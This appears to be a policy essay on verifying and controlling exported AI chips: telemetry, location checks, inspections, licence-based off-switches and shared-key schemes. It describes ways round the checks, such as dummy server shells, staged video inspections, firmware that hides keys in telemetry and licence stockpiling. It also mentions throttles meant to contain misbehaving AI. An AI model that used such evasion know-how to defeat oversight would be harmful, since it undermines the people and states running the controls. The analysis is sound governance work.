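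On 30 November NVIDIA extended the requirement to neoclouds outside the United States in general. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* describes the purpose as verifying which chips these companies have, and where, for Commerce Department audits. NVIDIA gave no start date. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that NVIDIA will also keep checking customer sites in person after delivery. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at International Computer Concepts, an American firm with an Asian hub in Malaysia, told Martin that his company would adopt the tool if promising to do so helped customers get approval for chips.

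NVIDIA can say it has kept its promise about hardware, since software does the tracking, using a key in the chip. But the tracking stayed opt-in for less than a year for foreign cloud companies, which had no say in the change. Its purpose also changed, from helping an operator maintain its machines to giving a foreign government evidence about that operator, yet the published list of fields still looks like one meant for maintenance. The cloud company with 10,000 chips should therefore ask which fields an auditor will receive. An audit of location and identity needs perhaps three of them.

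### Designs that disclose less

The least demanding change is to have the landmark server time the reply as before, but report only whether the chip is outside the prohibited country and delete the rest. This filter takes a few lines of code. It would weaken detection more than it appears to, because a smuggled chip rarely replies from China. In the Malaysian case that CNAS describes, a filtered check would have returned "outside China" for all 2,400 chips until the smuggler unplugged them, and nothing after that. Missing replies would then be the only clue, and legally held chips also stop replying when they break or sit in storage. An unfiltered log would at least give an inspector the last known neighbourhood. CSET wants the system to flag any chip outside its intended location, which a country-level answer cannot do. No vendor appears to sell the filtered version, although the underlying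 timing method works.

Another option is to keep the same measurement but change who runs the servers. CSET recommends a third party certified by BIS, but a buyer state might prefer to run its own servers so that the addresses and serial numbers of its ministries' chips stay in the country. However, the chip's signature proves only that the chip answered, and the response time appears only in the server's records. A buyer state protecting a smuggler could record 5 milliseconds instead of 50, and an American operator could overstate the delay and cast suspicion on an honest owner. Having each side run servers and comparing their times would expose many such lies, but it would again give the American side part of the data. CSET's version is a recommendation, and no government is known to operate such servers for AI chips.

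For rules on how much computing a site does, the chips could report only a total. Cryptographers have a simple way to do this without trusting any single collector. To report the number 40, a chip picks a random number, say 73, and sends 73 to one server and −33 to another. Every other chip splits its own figure the same way. Each server adds up what it received and publishes the sum. The two sums add up to the correct total, and neither server sees a real reading. In practice the numbers wrap around at a large fixed value, so that each share on its own looks random. Apple and Google used a scheme of this family for statistics from Covid exposure apps. For governed chips it remains an idea, and the earlier difficulty with tamper-resistant meters still applies, because the scheme adds up false readings along with true ones.

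A total also discards information that an inspector might want. If the data centre reports 40% utilisation for a quarter, nobody can tell from that figure whether it served a thousand small customers or one that used 8,000 chips for a few weeks. The total still lets an analyst repeat the estimate of 3 × 10²⁵ operations. To hide that too, the owner would have to report only whether the figure is above or below the legal threshold.

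Identifiers are harder to limit, because the check has to prevent one compliant chip from answering for ten smuggled ones. A chip could compute a tag from an internal secret and the number of the current week. The tag stays the same all week, so the checker can detect a second answer from the same chip. Tags from different weeks look unrelated, so nobody can use them to track the chip over time. The chip also attaches a group signature, which proves that the tag came from a genuine chip without revealing which one. Intel shipped a scheme of this kind, Enhanced Privacy ID, in ordinary processors, so mass production is possible, but AI chips carry individual certificates instead.

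The inspector learns that 9,600 of 10,000 chips answered, but not which 400 are missing. If each order forms its own group, he still knows which customer to visit, which is usually enough to begin an investigation. This privacy depends on the vendor not having kept a copy of the secrets when it made the chips, because with a copy it could compute every tag for every week. The network address can also link the answers unless the chips share a gateway, which adds a little delay and so widens the circle of possible locations by a few kilometres.

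Zero-knowledge proofs reveal the least about a chip's owner, because they convince a verifier that a statement is true and disclose nothing else. The data centre could collect a signed timing record for each chip, keep the records on its own machines, and publish a proof that, for each of the 10,000 chips in an order, a listed server measured a reply of under 10 milliseconds that week. The verifier would check the proof with a short calculation, without seeing any addresses, serial numbers or server names. Cryptocurrency networks use these proofs every day, which shows that the mathematics and software work at scale, but nobody is known to have applied them to a fleet of AI chips. The proof also can't show that the underlying records are accurate. It will still be valid if a smuggler has copied the chips' keys or a server has reported a false time. If a proof is rejected, an inspector learns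 almost nothing about where to look.

On-site checks need no remote signals. Inspectors visit, pick chips at random, and have each one sign a challenge on a handheld device that never leaves the building. If 500 of 10,000 chips are missing, a sample of 60 has about a 95% chance (1 − 0.95⁶⁰) of including at least one missing chip. If only 100 are missing, the chance falls to 45%. The signature matters because a visual check can fail. According to Tom's Hardware, US prosecutors allege that people linked to the server maker Super Micro used falsified papers and dummy server shells to help divert about $2.5 billion worth of servers, and sent the real machines onward after inspections.

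Inspection is the only alternative here that is already routine. It replaces a small, steady flow of data with occasional visits by foreigners, who see the racks, the cooling and the labels on the cages. A ministry may mind that more than a location signal. Inspection also leaves the months between visits uncovered. Video calls avoid the visit, but *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, from the Washington think tank IAPS, warns that owners can stage them or generate the footage with AI. It also suggests using timed replies as a first screen and sending inspectors only when something looks wrong. Timed replies don't cover shipping and storage, when the chips are in boxes.

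### The price of each kind of check

CSET's September 2026 study is the most thorough comparison of these options from the regulator's side. It assessed five kinds of method: physical inspections, mail-in inspections, video inspections, inventory software, and geolocation by satellite, network layout or timed reply. It judged whether each was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Jacob Feldgoise, one of the study's three authors, told Tavenner (2026) in *Should We Track AI Chips?* that only physical inspections and timed replies met all four criteria. The other methods fell short on security, and some also on accuracy or verifiability.

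The team then simulated more than 10 million scenarios, estimating what each of the two remaining methods would cost and how many diverted chips it would find. Physical inspection never found more diverted chips per dollar than timed replies did. The model has many uncertain inputs, however, and Feldgoise stresses that nobody knows the true scale of smuggling. Tavenner quotes one estimate that over 450,000 advanced chips were smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025. CSET describes the cost of location verification as "feasible but non-trivial" and warns that the method's shortcomings have received too little attention.

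Cost estimates from other work vary widely. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* (2024) put a software-only scheme at under $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. Transformer cites a later IAPS estimate of 100 to 500 new servers at roughly $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million annually. At that rate, $1 million would pay for ten servers for four years, so the estimates probably assume very different networks. Both are small compared with the chip trade. If a chip costs $30,000, $12.5 million a year would buy about 420 chips.

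The low cost of landmark servers also helps the buyer. A government that wanted five of its own would pay about $125,000 a year, and even an expensive privacy scheme would be a small part of a data centre's budget. Cost is therefore a weak reason to collect more than a check requires. CSET's ranking is also an incomplete guide for a buyer, because none of its four criteria measures how much information the owner gives up. A defence ministry might still prefer an inspection that finds fewer smuggled chips per dollar if it reveals less. Security critics raise another risk that the simulation may not capture. R Street Institute's *The Export Control Cascade Part 2* (2026) describes the proposed American mandate as a new "attack surface", and a central record of every exported chip's location would be a valuable target for theft.

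### Comparing the traffic with the list

A cloud company that buys the chips can check the published list of fields by installing the agent on a few servers, connecting them to the outside world only through a gateway it controls, and recording everything that leaves. The documentation describes an "in-band" agent, which runs on the server's main processor. Many servers also have a separate management controller with its own network port, so the recording has to include that port.

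Most of the captured traffic will be encrypted. If the agent accepts the certificate of the company's own gateway, the gateway can decrypt the messages and re-encrypt them. Otherwise, the company can build the agent from source and add a line of code that saves each message before encryption. NVIDIA also lets users write sample output to a local file. The engineers then check each field in the messages against NVIDIA's list and mark any that are missing from it.

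The amount of data sent provides a second check. Suppose a server has eight GPUs and the agent reports 60 readings per GPU every minute, at 100 bytes each. That makes 48,000 bytes a minute, or about 69 megabytes a day. If the gateway counts 200 megabytes in a day, the other 131 need an explanation. The recording should run for weeks and include restarts, firmware updates, idle periods and a real training job, since a program may behave differently under each. It should then continue for as long as the agent is in use, because a later version may send data that earlier ones did not.

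Some leaks would pass this test. Malicious firmware could hide an encryption key in the last digits of temperature readings, a few bits at a time, and every field would still match the list. The gateway can prevent this by rounding the numbers before it forwards them. It cannot round a signed attestation without breaking the signature, and some signature methods include a random component in which a dishonest chip could hide data. The buyer can limit this leak by allowing only one attestation a day. The gateway also cannot track the data after it reaches NVIDIA's servers or the Commerce Department. If the engineers find an unlisted field, they can block it the same afternoon. NVIDIA's response will show whether customers still manage their own telemetry, as the company promised in December 2025.

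## Removing or restricting the power to switch chips off

A gateway that checks outgoing traffic does not protect against remote disabling, so either the designer has to leave the power to disable out of the chip or the parties have to restrict its use. How much they need to restrict it depends on the kind of control the issuing state wants.

### From a report to a built-in switch

The mildest control is a chip that only reports information. The pending Chip Security Act would take this approach by making chipmakers track advanced processors and notify the government if they suspect that chips have reached prohibited users, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. This gives nobody the power to stop a chip. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* points out that a chip with a timed location check would keep working as designed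 even after someone moved it to another country. Officials can still punish the owner after a bad report, for example by blocking further sales, but they need a separate power for that.

Supporters of stronger limits object that an owner can turn off a reporting function. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI development, calls for tracking that is always on, because a mechanism the owner can disable cannot verify where a chip is. A buyer should ask how the tracking would be kept on, because if the chip stops working whenever the tracking stops, the reporting function is also a kill switch.

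A manufacturer can also set a fixed limit before sale. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (Ma and Forzani, 2026) describes US export controls as a static limit of this kind, since they cap the processing performance of chips sold to certain regions. Other proposals would limit communication between chips. Ansari describes one that grew out of a BIS request for comments. It would restrict a chip to exchanging less than one gigabyte per second with any chip outside an approved group. At one gigabyte per second, a terabyte takes about 17 minutes to send.

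A fixed limit on networking gives nobody the power to switch chips off, and nobody can tighten it in a later dispute. But it makes repairs difficult, because when a chip in an approved group fails, the others need some way to recognise its replacement. How to do this securely is an open question, according to O'Gara and colleagues. If only the vendor can approve replacements, the group shrinks each time a chip fails and the vendor doesn't approve a new one. The limit may also stop serving its purpose. Ansari cites startups that have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections, and he rates on-chip networking limits as speculative.

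Expiring licences let whoever holds the licence key decide, at each renewal, whether the chip keeps running. An off-switch built into the chip's circuits gives the key holder the same power, but its check is in hardware, which nobody can change after manufacture, rather than in firmware, which the vendor can replace.

### A licence in the firmware

*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) proposes a deliberately simple licence scheme that a vendor might deliver even to chips it has already sold. A regulator signs each licence, a small file containing a licence number, the identity of the chip it is for, and the number of clock cycles that chip may run. The paper's example allows 10¹⁵ cycles, which is a little under a week at 1.7 billion cycles a second, roughly the speed of an H100.

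The chip checks for a licence after secure boot and again whenever the current one runs out. The licence must name that chip, have a higher number than any the chip has used before, grant a reasonable number of cycles, and carry a signature that matches the regulator's public key. If the licence passes, the chip records its number in memory that the owner cannot rewrite, adds the cycles to its allowance and starts computing. Each clock cycle reduces the allowance. Without a valid licence, the chip sends an error message to request one and performs no computation.

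Petrie reported no prototype. He roughly estimated that a proof of concept would take three months and a more robust version six, but said a better estimate would require non-public details of the chips. From NVIDIA's product brief he inferred that the H100 has the necessary secure boot and protection against older firmware, but he could not tell whether it has enough spare permanent memory to record used licences. He also conceded that the scheme would not be fully secure, because someone with physical access might tamper with the wires that carry the meter's signal or disable the function that halts the chip, though he thought this would be difficult to do reliably to thousands of chips.

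He wanted one or more regulators to sign the licences, because a chipmaker might be reluctant to refuse them for fear of bad publicity. But the vendor signs the firmware, which contains the regulator's public key. With one update, the vendor could replace that key, and the chip would reject every licence the regulator had signed. Sharing the licence key among several parties would not prevent this.

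### A switch in the circuits

A firmware check has a few weak points on which a skilled attacker can concentrate. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) therefore proposes giving each of the chip's thousands of security blocks its own check. A block can control an operation as small as an addition or the choice between sending a data packet left or right. To get authorisation, a block generates a random 128-bit number and sends it to the authoriser, probably through the chip's owner. The authoriser signs a licence that is valid only for that number. The block checks the signature against a public key permanently built into its circuits and, if it is valid, raises its allowance.

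Each operation lowers the allowance by one, and when the allowance reaches zero, the block halts the operation it controls. The allowance also starts at zero every time the chip powers on. The random number stops an owner from using one licence twice. Petrie estimates the chance that a number repeats at about 10⁻²⁵, assuming a million chips with a thousand blocks each and two licences a day for five years.

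The paper's design is mainly meant to stop a secret project with a budget of about $1 billion from unlocking 10,000 or more chips. The project would have to disable most of the blocks on each chip without damaging the circuits next to them. The circuit sizes come from published components, and the paper reports no prototype. Ansari rates such switches as still requiring research and development.

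Petrie concedes that new hardware takes years to design and manufacture, and longer to displace older chips. He also acknowledges that the leading chip designers would have to cooperate, and that the blocks, though tiny, could complicate the chip's physical layout. A flaw in the blocks could stop legitimate use. If an attacker destroyed every copy of the authorisation key, the chips would be permanently useless, so he recommends keeping backups in several countries or regions. Outsiders could trust the design only after a detailed investigation of how the vendor designed and made the chip and installed its keys.

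He also acknowledges that each chip would have to send out about 10 kilobytes of random numbers to obtain its licences, which might worry owners who keep their data centres off the internet. That worry would be justified, because two of these 16-byte numbers could carry a stolen encryption key, and the gateway could not round them without invalidating the licences.

### Why inaction is enough

In both designs the chip stops unless someone keeps authorising it. Petrie explains that there is no reliable way to send an "off" signal to chips in unknown places that may be shielded and offline. A smuggler would block the signal. Blocking signals won't keep a chip running if it stops by default, but such a chip also stops for an honest buyer whose supplier no longer authorises it.

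An expiring licence is therefore a kill switch that takes effect when the issuing state fails to renew it, and the state need not admit that it has made a decision. Officials can leave an application under review for six weeks, or the licensing office can develop a backlog. Neither would break a vendor's promise never to send a shutdown command. A buyer needs a promise that also covers failure to renew and sets a deadline for each renewal.

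A chip could run until it received a signed order to stop, instead of stopping when its licence expired. This would protect the buyer completely, but the issuing state could then switch off only chips that stay connected, and smugglers would disconnect theirs. The practical ways to soften a licence still stop the chip by default, but after a longer time.

### Days of operation after a cut-off

The table shows how long the 10,000-chip data centre could run if the issuing state stopped signing its licences, and how much computing it could do in that time at the 40% utilisation assumed earlier. It leaves out hardware failures and restarts.

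| Arrangement | Days left after the cut-off | Operations still possible | What the issuing state loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30-day licences | 0 to 30 | Up to 1 × 10²⁵ | Little, since diverted chips stop within a month |
| 2-year licences | 0 to 730 | Up to 2.5 × 10²⁶ | A quick response to diversion, and most of its leverage in a short dispute |
| 30-day licences plus a 3-year reserve held by the buyer | 1,095 to 1,125 | About 3.8 × 10²⁶ | Nearly all leverage, apart from refusing to refill the reserve |

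Even monthly licences would leave the owner enough computing for one model at the EU's 10²⁵ threshold. Two-year licences would leave enough for 25.

The zeros in the second column matter most to the buyer. If renewal dates are spread evenly, 30-day licences expire on about 333 chips a day, and two-year licences on about 14. If all the two-year licences end on the same date, the issuing state can wait until then, and the long term gives no protection. The company can avoid this by renewing the two-year licences every year, so that they always have at least 365 days left.

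A reserve protects the buyer better because it does not depend on the date of the cut-off. If the company plans to use its chips for five years, a full three-year reserve would carry two-year-old chips to the end of their working life, so withholding new licences would no longer disable them. Each licence works on only one chip, so a thief who copied the reserve would gain nothing. A smuggler who shipped the chips and the reserve together could run the chips for three years, so an issuing state might insist that a third party hold the reserve.

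The firmware design lets a chip store several licences to avoid interruptions. But Petrie lists stockpiling among the attacks on his system, because it would let owners keep using their chips after a regulator had halted approvals. He would require each chip to prove, through attestation, that it has used its old licences before it gets new ones. A buyer who negotiates a reserve of licences is asking the regulator to give up this requirement.

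The main embedded design prevents anyone from stockpiling licences, because each licence must be signed for a random number that the chip has already produced. For buyers or regulators who distrust random number generators, Petrie sketches a variant in which each block instead combines its own identity with a counter. An authoriser could predict the resulting numbers and sign years of licences in advance. The owner could predict them too, so the chip could no longer hide stolen data in them. For daily licences over five years, the variant needs about 2,000 bits of permanent memory in each block.

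Restarts undermine long licence terms, because under the embedded design a chip loses its whole allowance when it powers off. If each server restarted for repairs or updates at random times, once every 60 days on average, about 6,100 of the 10,000 chips would still be running 30 days after the cut-off, about 3,700 after 60 days, and about 20 after a year. A power failure would stop all of them at once.

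The firmware design also loses the rest of the current licence at each restart, but the chip can then load another. With 30-day licences and the same rate of restarts, a three-year reserve would last about 2.4 years. Weekly licences would waste less, but the chip would have to record 156 licence numbers over three years, and Petrie guesses that it may have only tens or hundreds of spare bits for this. A buyer offered a "two-year licence" should ask whether it survives a loss of power.

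### Slower operation instead of a stop

A lapsed licence does not have to stop the chip entirely. O'Gara and colleagues divide a licensing scheme into the licence, the meter and the throttling action, and note that the throttling could restrict only one capability, such as memory transfers. How much this helps depends on how much performance remains. At the 1% in RAND's scheme, the 10,000 chips would do the work of 100, which is hardly better than stopping them. At 20% they would do the work of 2,000, perhaps enough to keep the most important services of banks and ministries running.

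Ma and Forzani tested finer ways to slow a chip in a detailed simulation of an A100, an older NVIDIA data-centre processor. A language model first reads the prompt and then generates its answer piece by piece. Making the chip's shared cache respond eight times more slowly cut generation speed by 80% and barely affected reading. Shrinking the cache to an eighth of its size mainly slowed reading instead. The slowdown settled within 80,000 clock cycles, less than a tenth of a millisecond. The method needed negligible extra circuitry, but nobody has built it into a chip.

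The proposed throttle is meant to contain AI systems that misbehave, so it sits where no software can see or change it. This is a drawback for a buyer, because a modest slowdown might pass for a software fault or an overheated rack, and the issuing state could use it with less embarrassment than a shutdown. The buyer should insist that the chip display its throttling state and that its circuits fix the minimum speed. It can also run the same test job every week on a few machines with unchanged software and cooling. A sudden 20% drop in speed on all of them would be hard to attribute to a fault or overheating.

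A grace period is another option. The chip might run at full speed for 180 days after its licence lapses, and then at half speed until a new one arrives. That would give the parties time to settle a dispute without the chip having to detect one, but it would give smugglers the same 180 days. To give the extra time only to honest owners, someone other than the issuing state would have to sign interim licences, which raises the question of who holds the signing keys.

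### Switches that arrive in an update

The firmware proposal depends on the vendor's ability to add functions to a chip after selling it. Petrie hoped that vendors could, within a year, extend licensing to chips already sold. He thought this would probably be simpler than the limits on cryptocurrency mining that NVIDIA introduced in 2021, because the firmware would not need to distinguish one kind of computation from another.

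Chips that block older firmware store the number of the lowest version they will run, and that number can only go up. Petrie suggests that owners raise it when they install the licensing firmware and prove this through attestation, after which they cannot return to older firmware. He mentions that owners who hesitate could be legally required to do this, or could lose their device warranty or the "presumption of approval" that BIS gives some buyers for future purchases. Consent under such pressure would not protect a buyer much.

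One remedy is to build chips that run new firmware only if both the vendor and the buyer have signed it. Each chip would need the buyer's public key in permanent memory and a signature check in start-up code that no update can replace. Until chips can do this, the cloud company has to rely on procedure. It can turn off automatic updates and hold each new version for review, including driver packages, which can contain firmware.

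Another remedy is the right to keep an old version of the firmware. This right is useful only if the vendor agrees not to raise the minimum version without the buyer's consent and to keep vouching for the old version in attestation. If the vendor stops vouching for it, the buyer's customers will no longer accept it.

Both remedies leave security holes open for longer. Petrie warns that attackers can exploit one flawed release indefinitely on chips that still accept it. On rented servers, such a hole might let one customer read another's data. Publishing a fix also shows attackers where to look, so if the vendor issues four security fixes a year and the buyer takes 30 days to review each, the chips could spend 120 days of the year with a publicly known hole. The issuing state has a further objection, which is that an owner who can return to older firmware can restore a version without the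 location check.

The parties could reduce these drawbacks if the vendor kept security fixes separate from new functions and showed the code to the buyer's reviewers before publishing each fix. The wait might then shrink from thirty days to two or three. The reviewers would still need the skill to notice a new function inside a supposed fix.

Embedded switches consist of thousands of security blocks that must be built into a chip when it is made. A vendor that sold chips without them could not add them later through an update. An update also cannot remove the blocks from chips that have them, or replace their public key if someone steals the matching private key.

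### When the vendor stops vouching for a chip

A vendor can refuse attestation by revoking a chip's certificate, removing a firmware version from its list of genuine code, or shutting down the checking service. Customers like the bank described earlier then withhold their data. CAIS Action Fund notes that major cloud providers use attestation to protect the integrity of their customers' work, so refusal can lead to a real loss of business.

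When the vendor refuses attestation, the chip still starts and computes, because secure boot does not require contact with the vendor. If 1,500 of a company's 10,000 chips serve customers who insist on attestation, the other 8,500 are unaffected and the company can give the 1,500 other work. A ministry that runs its own models on its own machines might lose nothing. Refusal becomes a full kill switch only if the chip's firmware or a licence scheme requires a successful check for the chip to run.

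The company can prepare by saving the certificates and the list of approved firmware and running its own checking server. The chip still has its private key, so its signatures remain valid, and the bank only has to agree to trust the company's server. Saved records do not cover chips or firmware that arrive later. The vendor may also have revoked a certificate because someone extracted the chip's key, so relying on saved records weakens security.

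*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) proposes regional attestation authorities, which could take over part of this job. They would be set up under bodies such as the African Union, ASEAN or Mercosur, and would check compliance and handle disputes so that rich countries don't control all verification. Such an authority could overrule a refusal it found to be political, if customers' software accepted its verdicts. It would still need certificates from the vendor for new chips.

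### NVIDIA's argument and the replies

In August 2025, NVIDIA argued against built-in controls in a post titled *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*. A week earlier, the Cyberspace Administration of China had questioned the company about its H20 chip. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *Nvidia says its AI chips have no 'kill switches and backdoors'*, the agency claimed that American AI experts had revealed mature tracking and remote shutdown technologies in NVIDIA's chips. The post also addressed Washington, where the White House and members of Congress had proposed location verification, though BusinessWorld reported that none of these proposals had yet become a formal rule.

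NVIDIA first argues that a kill switch would make its chips less secure, noting that they are also used in CT scanners, air-traffic radar and city traffic systems. It says good security relies on several layers so that no single fault can bring down a system, whereas a kill switch creates a single point of failure. It cites the Clipper chip, in which researchers found flaws that could have let malicious parties tamper with the system. NVIDIA likens a hardwired switch to a car whose dealer keeps a remote control for the parking brake. It rejects the comparison with phones that their owners can find or wipe remotely, because those functions are optional and under the user's control.

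The security argument has support from people who want hardware controls. Ma and Forzani list a single point of failure among the shortcomings of full-chip shutdown, and the paper proposing the embedded design acknowledges that faulty blocks could stop honest users. The argument is weaker as a description of NVIDIA's existing chips, because their firmware signing key is already a single point of failure. Anyone who stole it could sign an update that halts the chips. However, owners can decline to install an update, whereas they could not opt out of a shutdown circuit built into the chip.

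CAIS Action Fund replies that the comparison with the Clipper chip does not fit location checks, which would run as software and could not read a customer's data. It adds that the Chip Security Act says it does not require a kill switch. This is a good defence of location reporting, but it does not address NVIDIA's objection to licences and off-switches.

People who want enforceable limits disagree with NVIDIA about whether the owner should have any control. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) presents offline licensing as a pause button that governments or an international body could use to halt large AI projects on chips already in use if the risks grew. An owner who could override the button could ignore the pause. The paper also accepts that firmware versions, though quicker to introduce, may be vulnerable to well-funded tampering. That is a reason to build the limit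 into hardware, which would make it permanent.

Petrie can reply to the concern about a single point of failure that an attacker would have to defeat thousands of blocks, and that several parties could share the authorisation key. Of these two measures, only sharing the key makes wrongful locking harder, because all the blocks wait for the same authoriser and may share the same flaw. The number of blocks makes it hard to unlock a chip without permission. Ansari considers the main objection to remote disablement political, since it would concentrate leverage that many states would find unacceptable.

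NVIDIA's emphasis on user control has also become harder to sustain since it announced that neoclouds outside the United States must run Fleet Intelligence. Still, its phone comparison suggests a switch that few buyers would oppose, one controlled by the chips' owner. A cloud company could use it to disable stolen chips or stop a misbehaving AI system. The switch would not help against an owner who smuggles its own chips to China, which is the case the United States most wants to catch.

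## Sharing control of the keys among several parties

Several proposals would give the off-switch to a group, rather than to the owner or the issuing state, so that no member can use it alone. On a chip, this means dividing secret keys among the members. *Resourced Authority* (2026), a paper on governing AI agents, argues that whoever holds the key that signs licences is the governing authority. It says the holder could be a group of stakeholders, a regulator or an escrow agent.

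### What each key controls

The firmware signing key is the most powerful, because its holder can change what the chip does and whose other signatures it accepts. The holder of the licence key decides only whether a chip keeps running. Attestation depends on the vendor's certificate key, whose holder can disown a real chip or vouch for a counterfeit. Some proposals add a key for changing the rules a chip enforces, such as how many chips may work together or who may sign.

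The vendor holds the firmware and certificate keys today, so dividing the licence key alone would achieve little. The parties have to divide the firmware key first.

### Threshold signatures and escrow

One way to require five signatures out of seven is to store seven public keys on the chip and have the chip check and count the signatures individually. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) gives a short program that skips signatures from unknown signers, counts each signer once, and accepts the update as soon as it has enough valid signatures. This method requires chips with the check built in, but it lets anyone see who approved an update.

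A threshold signature needs only one public key. In a five-of-seven scheme, seven computers jointly generate the matching private key and each keeps a share, so the whole key never exists in one place. Each holder can use its share to produce a partial signature, and any five partial signatures combine into one ordinary signature. Each share is like a point on a curve. Just as it takes two points to determine a straight line, it takes five to determine the type of curve used here, so four holders' points are not enough.

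Because the chip receives an ordinary signature, a vendor could use this method for chips it has already sold. However, the firmware key for those chips already exists in one piece. The vendor could split it among seven holders and promise to destroy the original, but nobody could verify that no copies remained.

An escrow agent that holds the licence key can sign any licence, including ones for smuggled chips. The parties can limit this power by giving the agent a stock of signed licences for the cloud company's 10,000 chips instead of the key, so that it can only release or withhold them. The contract might tell the agent to release a month's licences if the issuing state has let a renewal lapse for 30 days without persuading an arbitrator that the chips have moved. The buyer then has to trust the agent to release them against Washington's wishes.

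### Seven holders and a threshold of five

Suppose seven holders share the licence key for the cloud company's chips: the vendor, an American agency, a standards body in a US-allied country, the buyer state, one of its neighbours, a Swiss university and an international organisation. If five must sign to renew a licence, any three holders can stop the chips by refusing. If the chips instead run until their licences are revoked, five holders must sign to stop them.

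If each of the seven holders acts wrongly one time in ten, independently of the others, the chance that none, one or two of them wrongly refuse a renewal is 47.8% + 37.2% + 12.4%, or 97.4%. That leaves about a 2.6% chance that three or more refuse and the chips stop. The chance that five or more wrongly sign a revocation is about 0.018%, roughly 145 times smaller.

The 2.6% chance of failure applies to each renewal. Over three years, the chance of at least one failure is about 61% with monthly renewals (36 in total) and about 7.5% with yearly ones. Some of these failures would only be delays, if a holder changed its mind the following week.

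It is generous to assume that these parties act independently. The vendor and the American agency answer to the same government, and the allied standards body may follow them. Suppose these three always act together and are wrong one time in ten. Their refusal alone would stop the chips, and so would refusals by at least three of the other four parties, so the chance of a wrongful stoppage is about 10.3%. A wrongful revocation needs signatures from the bloc and at least two of the others, and the chance of that is about 0.52%.

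Revocation looks much safer for the buyer, but a smuggler could block the revocation order. Expiring licences can give the buyer the same protection if the parties lower the threshold for renewal. If three of seven key holders are enough to renew, five must refuse before the chips stop. The lower threshold also raises the issuing state's risk of a wrongful licence, meaning one that keeps diverted chips running. The table shows this risk, assuming each holder wrongly signs one time in ten.

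| Signatures needed to renew | Refusals that stop the chips | Chance of a wrongful stop | Wrongful stop, bloc of three | Chance of a wrongful licence | Wrongful licence, bloc of three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 0.00001% | 0.001% | 52% | 41% |
| 3 | 5 | 0.018% | 0.52% | 2.6% | 10.3% |
| 4 | 4 | 0.27% | 3.4% | 0.27% | 3.4% |
| 5 | 3 | 2.6% | 10.3% | 0.018% | 0.52% |
| 7 | 1 | 52% | 41% | 0.00001% | 0.001% |

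A buyer will prefer the rows near the top of the table, and an issuing state those near the bottom. The one-in-ten figure is only an illustration, and in a real dispute the bloc would refuse deliberately. If the three American-aligned holders decided to stop the chips, they could do so alone under a threshold of five. Under a threshold of four, they would need one other holder to refuse as well, which has about a 34% chance at the one-in-ten rate. Under a threshold of three, they would need two others, which has about a 5% chance.

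The threshold can vary by decision. Petrie and Aarne suggest requiring more signatures for an update to the whole system than for a change to a setting within a fixed range. The seven holders could require three signatures to renew a licence and five to approve new firmware. Shared control could also be limited to the uses that worry governments most. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes a scheme in which several parties must approve the start of a frontier training run. Banks could then keep using the cloud company's chips even if the holders disagreed, provided the chips could reliably distinguish a frontier run from other work.

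### The flexHEG device

The most complete design for a chip under shared control is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (flexHEG). David "davidad" Dalrymple devised the original concept. An early memo, *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024), argued that governments can impose safety rules only if they can be sure that no credible effort would get around those rules. The British research agency ARIA then commissioned a three-part report, published in April 2025. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) gave the overview in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie and Aarne covered the engineering, and Aarne and Petrie (2025) covered agreements between states in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*. They start from the problem that rival states might accept checks by a trusted third party but cannot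 agree on one, and propose that the device take the third party's place.

Its main component is the guarantee processor, a small general-purpose computer between the AI chip and everything outside it. The processor can read, encrypt and sign the data and instructions that pass in and out. Processors on many chips can combine their records into one signed statement, for instance that training a model took fewer than a given number of operations, without disclosing the exact number. Petrie and Aarne favour an "interlock", in which all traffic has to pass through the guarantee processor, so that nobody needs to trust the AI chip's own record of its work. They would begin with the network card, which already sits on the path between servers and which companies other than the chip's designer can replace.

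The AI chip, its memory and the guarantee processor would share a tamper-proof enclosure. If someone tried to open it, sensors would wipe the secrets inside, including the key that signs the device's statements. The device could also blow microscopic fuses and ruin the chip permanently. Because that option resembles a kill switch to a buyer, the designers would build the tamper circuits separately from the guarantee processor, so that nobody could trigger them remotely. A clumsy repair could still destroy a chip, and one of Petrie and Aarne's design goals is to keep false alarms rare. IBM and Private Machines already sell devices whose enclosures meet the highest level of the US certification standard, but these protect cryptographic processors, which give off far less heat than AI chips.

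The guarantee processor can work without restricting anything, producing only the statements that the owner chooses to share. It can also enforce rules. Whoever sets up the device decides who makes those rules, which can be anyone from the owner alone to a group of states.

Shared keys would not reassure a state that distrusted the processor itself, so the plans call for a fully open design. Aarne and Petrie doubt that existing commercial designs would be enough, because vendors build them for lower stakes and hurry them to market. Even open designs can hide deliberate weaknesses, and Aarne and Petrie cite long-standing speculation that the US National Security Agency weakened two encryption standards. A suspicious state might insist on a new design that experts from rival countries develop together, justifying each choice to one another.

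If that much cooperation is impossible, two blocs could each build a guarantee processor to the same specification, and the chip would work only while their outputs matched. Each processor would block back doors in the other. Aarne and Petrie suggest this might raise the cost of the security hardware from 5% to 10% of the chip's cost. But either bloc could stop the chip by making its processor disagree. Petrie and Aarne describe a version with three processors and a two-thirds vote, so that a single saboteur could not stop the chip.

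### How several states would change the rules

In Aarne and Petrie's basic scheme, every member of a small set of "approvers", probably major states or blocs, must sign any change to the rules. Each version of the rules expires after a set time, such as three months, and a chip that reaches the expiry date without an update locks down. If the approvers cannot agree on a new version, a majority can extend the current one.

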